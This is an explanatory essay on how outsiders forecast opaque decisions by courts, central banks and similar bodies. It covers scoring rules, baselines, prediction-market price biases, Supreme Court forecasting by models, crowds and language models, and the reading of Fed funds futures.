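# How well outsiders can forecast secretive institutional decisions, with lessons for AI

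## What makes a decision hard to see, and how is a forecast of it scored?

Courts, central banks, conclaves, ruling parties and company boards make many of their most important decisions in private. Such a decision is opaque, meaning that the public learns of it only when somebody announces it, leaks it or works it out from its effects. Investors, lawyers, diplomats and gamblers have long tried to find out sooner. They are outsiders, people with no access to the institution's deliberations or private documents. Outsiders now face the same problem with frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. These labs decide in private when to release a model and how much risk to accept. Some governments also build AI systems in secret, which presents outsiders with the same problem.

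Anecdotes are a poor guide to how well outsiders forecast secretive decisions, because people remember the famous hits and misses and forget the routine forecasts. Measuring outsiders' accuracy requires forecasts recorded in advance, preferably as probabilities, and a scoring method that forecasters cannot game.

### Three obstacles

An outsider can fail to foresee an opaque decision for three reasons. The institution may have already decided and kept quiet. It may not have decided yet, so insiders do not know either. Or it may never disclose what it decided, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

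Intelligence analysts distinguish puzzles, whose answers exist but are hidden, from mysteries, whose answers do not exist yet. *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis* (Treverton and Gabbard, 2008), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses the question of whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of a puzzle, because the United States could have settled it with information that was available in principle. A mystery concerns something future and contingent, and no information could resolve it definitively. On the eve of the 2025 conclave that elected Pope Leo XIV, the next pope's name was a mystery in this sense, since the cardinals had not yet voted.

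A decision that has been made but kept secret leaves traces, and a single good leak can move an outsider's forecast from 30% to near certainty. If nobody has made the decision yet, some uncertainty will remain however good the sources are, and the outsider has to rely on base rates (how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases) and the institution's reaction function (how its decisions regularly respond to publicly observable conditions).

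A decision can also go from unmade to made but secret within days. Suppose a committee votes on Tuesday and announces the result on Friday. A forecaster on Monday is predicting how the committee will vote, while a forecaster on Thursday is trying to find out a result that a dozen people already know. If the Thursday forecasts are much more accurate, that may simply be because one of those people leaked the result.

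Non-disclosure delays scoring, because a forecast cannot be scored before its resolution, the ruling on whether the event happened under criteria written in advance. For some decisions the disclosure lag, the time until the public first has reliable knowledge, is decades. Long lags probably also skew forecasters' records, because the decisions that are disclosed are unlikely to be a random sample. Institutions publicise what flatters them, and whistleblowers reveal scandals. Forecasters can partly address these problems by predicting an observable stand-in, such as a publication or a resignation, but that changes the question.

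### Who makes the forecasts

Outsider forecasts come in four main kinds. The oldest is expert judgement, where someone who knows the institution says what it will do, often without giving a number. A statistical model estimates the outcome from recorded features of past cases. A crowd forecast pools many individual estimates. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent predictions more weight, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* reports that this median beats most of the forecasters who contribute to it. The last kind is a market price, from a bookmaker or a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Among prediction markets, recent research best covers Kalshi, which US regulators license, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain.

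AI systems now produce forecasts too, usually by searching for recent news and averaging the output of several models. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several such systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation, because the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. An AI system without access to the deliberations still faces the same obstacles described above as any other outsider.

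### Accuracy, calibration and two scores

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the outcome the forecaster considered most likely actually happened. A forecaster who predicts seven out of ten decisions correctly has an accuracy of 70%. Accuracy ignores the forecaster's confidence, so a prediction made with 51% confidence counts the same as one made with 99%.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of twenty events and fourteen of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. For an event that happens half the time, a forecaster who says 50% on every occasion is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who says 90% on half of the occasions and 10% on the rest is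 equally well calibrated if the event happens at those rates, and also distinguishes between the cases.

A score that captures both qualities came from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed subtracting the result (1 if the outcome happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability, squaring the difference, and adding up the squares for all possible outcomes. The Brier score is the average of these sums over many forecasts. It runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome. In the example just given, the forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.50 and the one who separates the cases scores 0.18.

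The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a forecast that comes true scores 0.36 if it was made at 70% and 1.20 if it was made at 30%. The two scores treat extreme confidence very differently, as shown by an invented example in which a board chooses between candidates A, B and C.

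| Forecast for A / B / C | Brier if A wins | Brier if B wins | Log if A wins | Log if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| One third each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 98% / 1% / 1% | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.02 | 4.61 |

Unlike the Brier penalty, the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Metaculus points out that going from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by a further 2.3 if wrong. The site therefore accepts only forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%.

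Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score over the two outcomes is 2q(1−q) + 2(p−q)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 80% expects a score of 0.32 by stating 80% and a worse score of 0.40 by stating 100%. Some plausible alternatives are not proper. If the score were just the probability given to the correct outcome, a forecaster asked whether a fair die will show a six would do better on average by saying 5% than by saying 17%.

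Forecasting records are hard to compare when they were scored under different conventions. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the Brier score for yes-or-no events as a single squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. This is half of Brier's original figure, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 instead of 0.50. They also note that different proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The forecasting tournament Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, so a ranking on one may not hold on the other.

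### What to compare a score with

A score means little without a baseline, a simple forecast that a skilled forecaster must beat. If a court overturns the ruling under review in two cases out of three, a person who knows nothing about law can say "overturn" every time and be right 67% of the time. An expert who is right 70% of the time beats that baseline by only three percentage points. The gap can also be small in practice. The statistical model in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) correctly predicted 70.2% of US Supreme Court outcomes over nearly two centuries, but over the past century it beat a baseline tuned with hindsight by only about 5%.

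Scoring probabilities makes the comparison sharper. Always naming the more common outcome with full certainty gives that same 67% accuracy but a Brier score of 0.67, which is worse than the 0.50 from always saying 50%. Stating the base rate itself, two thirds against one third, scores 0.44, so a forecaster has to score lower than that to improve on the base rate. Brier gave a real example of ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the best possible constant forecast was 30%, which would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. Meteorologists often express this improvement as a skill score. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) defines it as one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the base-rate score. Brier's forecasters had a skill score of about 0.55, meaning they removed a little over half of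 the constant forecast's error.

The choice of baseline can make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. The Baseline score on Metaculus compares yes-or-no forecasts with a flat 50%, and a perfect forecast earns +100. If an institution does the same thing nine times out of ten, a person who always forecasts a 90% chance of that action would average about +53 without knowing anything about any particular case.

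### How many cases, and how far ahead

A surprising outcome rarely refutes a forecast, though people often treat it as if it does. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of ten favourites should expect three of them to lose. If the forecasts are right and the cases are independent, the chance that all ten win is under 3%. So a forecast has not failed just because an outcome given a 30% chance happens. That outcome favours a forecaster who said 30% over one who said 5% by a factor of six, but it is a single observation and could be due to luck.

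Separating skill from luck takes more cases than most people expect. Telling a true accuracy of 70% from a known baseline of 67% takes roughly 900 independent cases at the usual statistical standard. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had seven AI models forecast 104 football matches. Their Brier scores ran from 0.506 to 0.546, and none of the 21 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Few closed institutions offer even 104 comparable decisions.

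Forecasts of rare events are harder to score. Suppose an outcome has a 2% chance on each occasion and a forecaster correctly says so. There is a 36% chance that it never happens in fifty occasions, in which case a rival who said 0% every time would get a perfect score and beat the better forecaster. Only a long record, or data pooled from many similar institutions, would show that the rival was wrong.

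Any record of a forecast also needs to state its horizon, the time between the forecast and the decision or announcement it concerns. For the committee that votes on Tuesday and announces on Friday, the horizons for the vote and the announcement differ, and a forecast made on Thursday has only a horizon for the announcement. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question, so early predictions count, while a "spot" score measures the forecast at a single moment.

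A question with a deadline, such as "Will this happen before 2030?", can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end. If scoring stopped when the question resolved, forecasters could raise their scores by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus prevents this by counting each day between an early resolution and the scheduled close, with a score of zero.

### Reading a probability off a price

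A prediction-market contract typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. In practice there is no single price. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether US inflation for April 2025 would exceed 0.3%. Six days before the figure came out, a buyer could get Yes for 32 cents or No for 72 cents. The two prices add up to $1.04, so the implied probability is somewhere between 28% ($1 minus the No price) and 32% (the Yes price).

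Bookmakers' odds need a similar correction, because the implied chances add up to more than 100% and the excess is the bookmaker's margin. If two outcomes have implied chances of 66.7% and 40%, dividing each by their total of 106.7% corrects them to 62.5% and 37.5%.

Even a clean price may not equal traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues cite a simple model by the economist Charles Manski in which a price p could reflect an average belief anywhere from p² to 2p−p². For a 30-cent contract, that is 9% to 51%. In other models, which make different assumptions about how people bet, the price matches the average belief. A better test is to compare prices with how often contracts win, and Kalshi's prices do fairly well on it. Across more than 300,000 prices, more expensive contracts won more often, roughly in line with their price.

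Bettors tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern known from racetracks for decades as the long-shot bias. Buyers of Kalshi contracts under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Ignoring fees, if that loss applied evenly, a 5-cent contract would win about 2% of the time. The size of the bias is uncertain, however. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar overall, with a margin of error that includes zero. When they grouped related contracts by event and weighted each event equally, the same purchases gained 4.1 cents per dollar. In politics, though, the usual bias appeared in both of their main calculations.

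Fees are one of several mechanical causes that push in the same direction. During the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged anyone who accepted an offer $0.07 × P × (1−P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. Before rounding up, that is 7% × (1−P) of the stake, or 6.7% on a 5-cent contract and 0.4% on a 95-cent one. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows in a model that fees alone can produce a form of long-shot bias.

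Another cause is that traders' money stays locked up until the contract settles. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months the No side traded around 96 cents. A buyer of No would have earned about 4.2% for tying up money for most of a year, which was not clearly a good return, so few people had reason to push the price higher. Reading the remaining 4 cents as a 4% chance would have greatly overestimated the probability.

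Thin trading also adds noise to prices. The inflation market had only $33.60 worth of Yes contracts on offer at the best price, so a small order could have moved the quote. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared Kalshi's election prices with statistical models. Only one model clearly beat the exchange, and it did so in House district contracts, which were six days old and had drawn less than a thousandth of the money in Kalshi's election markets. The sample was too small to rule out that the exchange's prices were unusually inaccurate that week.

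Mid-range prices are safer to read as probabilities, but their meaning still depends on the subject and the time left before resolution. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) found that political prices sit too close to 50%: a 70-cent contract a week before resolution corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Weather prices, by contrast, are too extreme in the last two days. In *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) found long shots overpriced mainly far from resolution and favourites overpriced in the final twelve hours, even as the overall score improved. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) likewise found that Kalshi's sports contracts were well calibrated midway through their life but poorly calibrated near expiry. Scores can improve while calibration worsens because incoming news improves the score more than the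 bias worsens it.

These corrections may not apply well to closed institutions. Only 6,609 of the 210,608 Kalshi contracts in Le's data were about politics, and those mix government policy with elections, where millions of people decide and pollsters can ask them how they will vote.

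## How well do outsiders predict the US Supreme Court?

Unlike most closed institutions, the US Supreme Court gives outsiders a steady supply of comparable decisions. In recent decades it has ruled on roughly 50 to 90 argued cases each term, which runs from October to early summer. Most rulings either reverse or affirm the lower court's decision, and the published opinions show how each justice voted.

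Most of what goes into a decision is public too. The Court generally hears a case if four of the nine justices agree to take it. Outsiders can then read the lower court's ruling and both sides' briefs, look up each justice's past votes, and listen to the oral argument, in which the justices question the lawyers. Deliberations after the argument are secret. The justices meet alone, usually within days, and take a preliminary vote. One of them drafts an opinion for the majority, and drafts circulate inside the Court for weeks or months, during which justices can change their votes.

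A forecast made before argument concerns a vote that nobody has taken. A month later, there is usually a provisional result, which the justices and their clerks know but very rarely leak. The major exception came in May 2022, when the news outlet Politico published a draft majority opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The draft, which Justice Samuel Alito had written by February, overruled *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognised a constitutional right to abortion. The Court confirmed the next day that the draft was genuine, and in June it issued a ruling with the same result and much of the same text. Anyone forecasting the case after the leak only had to judge whether five justices would still support that result, so a correct prediction from those weeks is weak evidence of forecasting skill. The main contests described below took place in other Court terms.

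### The reversal baseline

The justices tend to take cases they suspect the lower court got wrong, so the standard baseline is to predict "reverse" every time. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) reports a reversal rate of 63% of cases and 57% of individual votes over 35 recent terms. The rate varies by term. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) counts 41 reversals in 56 cases, or 73%, in the term that began in October 2024. A forecaster who got 75% of that term's cases right would have beaten the baseline by one case.

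In the data from 1816 to 2015 that Katz and colleagues used for their statistical model, the Court affirmed in about 60% of cases. Before 1925, when Congress gave the Court broad control over which cases it hears, it had to take many appeals that it might otherwise have refused. A forecaster who used the base rate from the whole record would therefore expect today's Court to affirm, when it usually reverses.

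### The 2002 contest

For the Supreme Court term that began in October 2002, two political scientists and two law professors compared a statistical model's predictions with those of legal experts, posting both sets online before each argument (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, 2004).

The model used six facts about each case:

- the appeals court it came from
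- the area of law
- the type of petitioner, the party asking for reversal (an employer, for instance, or the federal government)
- the type of respondent, the opposing party
- whether the lower court had ruled in a liberal or a conservative direction
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

An algorithm used the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together to build classification trees, which are chains of simple questions that end in a predicted vote. The first question in the tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote, was whether the lower court's ruling was liberal. If it was, the tree predicted she would vote to reverse. That term the Court heard two challenges to affirmative action in university admissions, one about undergraduates and one about a law school. The six facts were the same in both cases,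 so the tree predicted she would vote to reverse in both. O'Connor voted to reverse in the undergraduate case and to affirm in the law school case.

The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a justice. They predicted cases in their own fields and could consult any source they liked. The model predicted 51 of 68 case outcomes correctly (75.0%), while 59.1% of the experts' 171 predictions were correct. The experts did slightly better on individual votes, with 67.9% correct against the model's 66.7%. They did worse on outcomes largely because they were worst at predicting O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case.

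This famous result is weaker than it looks. The model's lead over the experts is statistically significant if each expert prediction counts separately (p = 0.025). If the experts on each case are instead given one majority verdict, they were right in 40 cases, wrong in 21 and tied in 7. Splitting the ties in proportion to the experts' overall accuracy raises their score to about 65%, and the remaining gap could easily be luck (p = 0.26). The experts also did clearly better than the model on technical disputes about court procedure, though there were only eight such cases. In one of them, the model's prediction was a reversal by a single vote, while all three experts assigned to the case correctly predicted a unanimous affirmance.

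The individual experts were right 59.1% of the time, less than the long-run reversal rate of 63%. They might have done better by predicting a reversal every time.

### A model for any term

The 2002 trees worked only while the same nine justices sat together. The later model by Katz and colleagues can handle changes in the Court's membership. It is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a random part of the data. To predict each term, the researchers trained it only on earlier terms. It used facts about the case, how often each justice had voted to reverse or had dissented, and how far the justice's usual ideological direction was from that of the lower court's ruling. It correctly predicted 71.9% of more than 240,000 individual votes and, as mentioned above, 70.2% of case outcomes.

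One of the model's inputs was the time between argument and decision. Fast decisions are often unanimous, so a long wait is informative, and outsiders can see how long a case has been pending. But the final figure is known only when the decision comes out, so a forecast that uses it has almost no lead time. When Stiglitz reran the model on the October 2024 term, it got 75% of cases right. Using only what outsiders knew at the time of argument, it got 73%, the same as always predicting reversal. A retrained and slightly simplified version of the 2002 trees got 72%. At least in that term, these older methods predicted the winner only about as well as the base rate did.

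### Crowds, and a rule chosen afterwards

FantasySCOTUS, which the law professor Josh Blackman launched in 2009, is a free online league where anyone can predict how each justice will vote. The 2017 crowd study by Katz and colleagues covers more than 600,000 predictions by over 7,000 participants in the 2011 to 2016 terms. In its headline result, a crowd correctly predicted 80.8% of case outcomes.

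The 80.8% came from the league's 22 top-ranked participants who had predicted at least five earlier cases, with more weight on the higher ranks. A simple majority of everyone who predicted a case was right 66.4% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always predicting "reverse". To do better, the researchers had to choose whose predictions to count and how to weight them. Following whoever had the best record so far scored 65.7%, or 72.8% when that leader had to have predicted at least five earlier cases.

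The researchers tried 277,201 such rules, each using only information available before the decision. But they identified the best rule after seeing six years of results, and a person choosing a rule in 2011 couldn't have known which one it would be. They call 80.8% a ceiling and also report the average, which was 9.5 percentage points above the baseline, or about 74%. That seems the fairer estimate of what a sensible rule would have achieved. All but eight of the rules beat the baseline on case outcomes, which is good evidence that filtering for experienced, accurate participants helps. The evidence would be stronger if the rules were independent, but they overlap heavily and were all tested on the same 425 cases.

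The league has since shrunk. In *Justice Alito* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Blackman attributed this partly to the Court becoming more predictable and partly to AI, which he considers far more accurate than the algorithm he helped build. He gave no figures for the AI forecasts.

### A language model on the October 2024 term

Stiglitz fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, on about fourteen terms of Supreme Court cases. For each case, the model received structured information drawn from the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the argument transcript, and gave a probability that each justice would vote to reverse. A simulation then combined the nine probabilities into a forecast for the case, allowing for justices' tendency to vote together.

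The October 2024 term allows a direct comparison of the methods, because Stiglitz scored or collected results for all of them.

| Method | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 73% | 65% |
| Trees from the 2002 contest, retrained | 72% | 68% |
| Random forest, using facts known at argument | 73% | 68% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | 81% |
| Language model without oral argument | 71% | 70% |
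| Language model with oral argument | 82% | 74% |

The language model predicted case outcomes most accurately, while the crowd was best at predicting justices' individual votes. The crowd had some advantages because its members could read commentary and wait until just before the ruling, whereas the model's predictions were final when oral argument ended.

The model's lead over the always-reverse rule in predicting case outcomes rests on the nine cases where their predictions differed. The model correctly predicted seven affirmances that the rule missed, and wrongly predicted affirmance in two cases that were reversed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The model got 46 of 56 cases right overall, but with a sample that small, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Stiglitz also urges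 caution about the sample size.

The results are similar for the model's probabilities. Stiglitz reports a Brier score of 0.17 for votes, using the convention that halves Brier's original figure, and compares it with 0.35 for predicting reversal with certainty. A tougher baseline, predicting the term's actual reversal rate for every vote, would have scored 0.23. The model's error was about a quarter lower than that baseline's on votes and a little under a fifth lower on cases. The improvement is real but far smaller than the halving that the first comparison suggests.

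### Did the model already have the answers?

A language model tested on old cases may have been trained on the rulings. Stiglitz guarded against this by training on terms up to October 2023 and testing on the next one. Meta released the model he used, Llama 3.1, in July 2024, before any of the test rulings existed. But Stiglitz used other, more advanced language models, which he does not name, to extract the legal stakes and other features from the documents. If those models had been trained on the rulings, their descriptions could have contained clues about who won.

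The results make a large leak of this kind unlikely. The version without oral argument still received the extracted legal stakes, and on case outcomes it did slightly worse than always predicting reversal. If the descriptions of those stakes had revealed the winner, it should have scored much better. A leak through the argument features is harder to rule out, because if the model that rated the tone of the justices' questions had access to the outcome, that might have changed its ratings.

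Research on other courts shows why it is worth checking for leaked or memorised rulings. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) studied models that predicted UK employment tribunal rulings from texts written after the decision. A model given only the phrases that leaked the result, about 4% of the features, did nearly as well as models given the full text. When the researchers removed the leaks and retrained the models, accuracy recovered almost completely, so the models had been relying on leaks they didn't need. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) tested for memorisation by comparing accuracy on decisions published from 2025 onwards with accuracy on decisions up to 2023. Every model was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points less accurate on the newer decisions. Memorisation should have made the drop larger for models that could have seen only the older decisions, but their drop was no larger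 than that of the other models.

The cleanest solution is to test models on rulings issued after the models' release. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the October 2025 term, which began after all four models were released. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but the study concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of their accuracy on individual justices came from knowing how those justices normally line up, and little came from analysing the case.

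### What oral argument adds

In the table, the language model beat the baseline on case outcomes only when it had the oral argument. The argument raised the number of affirmances it identified from 3 to 7 of 15. It helped this model distinguish the minority of cases that the Court would affirm from the reversals the model would have predicted anyway.

Court-watchers have long believed that justices' questions at oral argument hint at how a case will come out. Stiglitz recounts that John Roberts, now the Chief Justice, looked at 28 cases and found that the side that received more questions lost 86% of the time, probably because justices press hardest on the side they doubt. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) describes how later researchers have also counted words, looked at negative and positive language, and measured how often justices interrupt each other.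 Stiglitz's comparison shows how much the questions add to what the briefs and past votes already reveal, which Roberts's figure does not. The gain is 11 percentage points on cases and 4 on votes.

Including the oral argument improved predictions for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch by ten points or more, but barely helped for Alito, Thomas or Barrett. Each figure is based on fewer than 60 votes, so the ranking could well change in another term.

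Oral argument may also help explain why one journalist did better than the experts in 2002. Epstein, in *Introduction to the Symposium* (2004), reports that Linda Greenhouse of the New York Times correctly predicted 12 of 16 cases that term, matching the model's 75%. The experts had to predict before argument, whereas Greenhouse relied heavily on it. She also chose which cases to predict, and 16 is a tiny sample.

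Oral argument can still badly mislead listeners. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) describes *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police use of phone-location records to find who was near a crime scene. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow the practice. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search under the Constitution, though the justices had seemed unreceptive to that argument. Three commercial legal AI tools came closer. In a test that the National Law Review published before the ruling, all three predicted that Chatrie would win a reversal, two by a 5–4 vote and one by 7–2. This counts only slightly in the tools' favour, because reversal was already the likelier outcome given the base rate.

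### The tariff case

Prediction markets continuously recorded how outsiders' expectations changed in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the biggest case of the October 2025 term. The Court had to decide whether a 1977 emergency-powers law allowed President Trump to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. Lower courts had twice ruled that it did not, so a forecaster who always predicts reversal would have predicted a win for Trump.

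Polymarket's traders put Trump's chances of winning the Supreme Court tariff case as high as 52% on 4 September 2025 and at 36% on 4 November, according to Wall Street Journal figures relayed in Raw Story's *Betting market shift spells doom for Trump's tariffs in Supreme Court case*. The justices heard argument the next day, and after several conservatives sounded sceptical, the price fell to 22%. On Kalshi it fell by 20 points to 25%, as Fox Business reported in *Prediction markets put Trump tariff win at 24%*. The fall from 36% to 22% implies that traders thought such a hearing was about twice as likely if Trump was going to lose as if he was going to win, which makes it substantial but far from conclusive evidence.

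The odds then changed little for three and a half months. About a week before the ruling, Trump's chances were 29% on Kalshi and 30% on Polymarket, according to Asianet Newsable. On the morning of 20 February 2026, they were 24% on Polymarket, according to Benzinga's *$130 Billion On The Line* (2026). The Court struck down the tariffs later that morning.

The justices usually take a preliminary vote within days of the argument, so a small group of people probably knew who was winning for most of the wait. Yet the price on the last morning was about the same as on the afternoon of the argument, as you would expect if traders were relying on public information. There is no sign in the price that someone with inside knowledge was trading heavily.

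The final 24% has a Brier score of 0.12 on the original scale, compared with 0.50 for a coin flip and 0.87 for a forecast based only on a 66% reversal rate. The markets clearly beat the base rate here. But this was a single case that drew far more money and attention than most, so we can't tell from it how accurate the markets are on the Court's other cases.

### Vote splits, reasoning and timing

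The winner is the easiest thing people try to predict about a Supreme Court case. Vote splits are harder, and language models tend to expect too much ideological conflict when predicting them. The Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes a model that read the briefs for the October 2024 term and predicted unanimous decisions in 21% of cases and 6–3 votes in 42%, but 42% of the decisions were unanimous. Stillwell and Harrington found the same tendency a year later in four different models, particularly in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

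Lopsided votes aren't reliably easy to predict, either. In Stiglitz's test, the fine-tuned model picked the right winner in 89% of 6–3 cases but only 60% of 7–2 cases. The FantasySCOTUS crowd did about as well on the 6–3 cases and got only half of the 7–2 cases right. The model's most consistent weakness was predicting affirmances. It predicted only one of the six unanimous affirmances that term. When it had little information about a case, it seems to have relied on the base rate, which works well on average but fails on affirmances.

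In the tariff case, traders predicted the number of votes for Trump well but gave less indication of which justices would cast them. Kalshi (2026) reports that early in 2026 traders on its market expected three justices to side with Trump, and three did. One was Brett Kavanaugh, while Neil Gorsuch, another Trump appointee, voted against the tariffs. Benzinga had judged from the argument that only Alito appeared sympathetic.

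Nobody seems to have a good scored record of predicting the Court's reasoning, which often matters more to lawyers than who wins. A ruling can strike down one policy but leave room for a near-identical one, or it can settle a rule for the whole country. Martin and colleagues thought a statistical model could in theory forecast legal principles, but only if researchers found a reliable way to code the arguments in past cases. In the tariff case, the justices wrote six separate opinions, according to The High Court Report, a podcast on the Court, so even a forecaster who named the winner and the vote count would have had much left to predict.

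Timing is also hard to predict, because the Court announces the days on which it may issue opinions but never which decisions are ready, as Bloomberg explained in *Supreme Court Sets Wednesday for Next Opinions Amid Tariff Watch* (2026). An article by Kalshi had said that the tariff ruling was expected in the first half of January. When the Court issued only a criminal ruling on 9 January, shares of companies exposed to the tariffs fell. Traders later put the chance of a decision before 1 March at 62%. The ruling did come before then, but that morning traders on Polymarket put the chance of a decision by the end of the day at 18%.

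## Why are central bank decisions usually known the day before?

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, announces well ahead when it will make a decision, unlike the Supreme Court, and by the day before a meeting most outsiders expect the right result. Its Federal Open Market Committee has twelve voting members and normally meets in private eight times a year to set a target for the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. Until 1994, outsiders sometimes struggled to work out what the committee had already done, let alone what it would do next.

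### From secret changes to published statements

Before February 1994 the Fed did not announce changes to its target. Its trading desk in New York bought and sold government securities to push the market rate towards the new target, and traders tried to infer that target from the desk's operations and the rate itself. Poole and Rasche (2003), in *The Impact of Changes in FOMC Disclosure Practices*, used newspaper reports to check whether traders noticed the changes. Before August 1989, when many changes were smaller than a quarter of a percentage point, traders were mostly still unaware of a change the next day. The Fed then began moving only in multiples of a quarter point, and from then until February 1994 traders detected all but four changes by the next day.

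The Fed issued its first statement on 4 February 1994, announcing its first rate rise in five years. The move surprised investors, and the Dow Jones share index fell 2.4% that day (Rugaber, 2026, *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s decision to drop forward guidance*). The Fed then disclosed more in stages. In 1997 it publicly acknowledged that it set policy through a numerical target. In 1999 it began announcing major shifts in its view of the outlook, in 2000 it started issuing a statement after every meeting, and in 2002 it added the names of committee members who dissented. Ben Bernanke, who became chair in 2006, introduced press conferences after every other meeting, and Jerome Powell later held one after every meeting. The Fed also came to rely on forward guidance, which means telling the public where it expects interest rates to go.

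### Reading a forecast off a futures price

Since October 1988, traders have been able to bet on the federal funds rate through futures contracts. A contract settles at 100 minus the average rate over a calendar month, so its price before settlement shows the average rate traders expect.

Take a 30-day month in which the committee meets on day 15 and any change takes effect on day 16. The rate is now 4.00% and the contract trades at 95.90, which implies an average of 4.10% for the month. The first 15 days are at 4.00%, so the last 15 must average 4.20%:

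(30 × 4.10 − 15 × 4.00) ÷ 15 = 4.20

If the committee will either leave the rate at 4.00% or raise it to 4.25%, an expected rate of 4.20% is four fifths of the way to a rise, so the implied probability of a rise is 80%.

This calculation assumes that only two outcomes are possible. The same price would also fit a 40% chance of a half-point rise and a 60% chance of no change. The calculation also assumes that the committee will make no other change that month and that the market rate will stay on target, though it can drift.

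Finally, it assumes that the price contains no risk premium, the extra that traders may pay to protect themselves against a change in rates. In the example, an error of one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) in the expected monthly average shifts the probability of a rise by eight percentage points. The error is magnified when the meeting is late in the month. Kuttner (2000), in *Monetary Policy Surprises and Interest Rates*, calculates that with two days left, a premium of one basis point becomes an error of 15 basis points, more than half of a quarter-point move. Analysts can avoid this magnification by using the next month's contract, if the committee has no meeting that month.

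Kuttner used these contracts to measure how much each decision surprised traders. He took the change in the contract's implied rate on the day of the decision and scaled it up to account for the days left in the month. A steady premium cancels out because it affects the price on both days. In the example, a rise to 4.25% would lift the expected monthly average from 4.10% to 4.125%, and doubling the difference gives a surprise of 5 basis points. If the committee left the rate alone, the surprise would be 20 basis points. *Assessing Monetary Policy Effects Using Daily Fed Funds Futures Contracts* (Hamilton, 2007) generalised the method to allow for gaps between the market rate and the target, and for traders who learn of a change gradually.

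### How much the surprises shrank

Kuttner lists all 42 changes to the target between June 1989 and February 2000. The averages below use the absolute sizes of the changes and surprises he reports.

| Period | Rate changes | Average change (basis points) | Average surprise (basis points) | Surprise as share of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 to September 1992 | 24 | 28 | 15 | 52% |
| 1994 | 6 | 42 | 11 | 26% |
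| 1995 to February 2000 | 12 | 27 | 6.5 | 24% |

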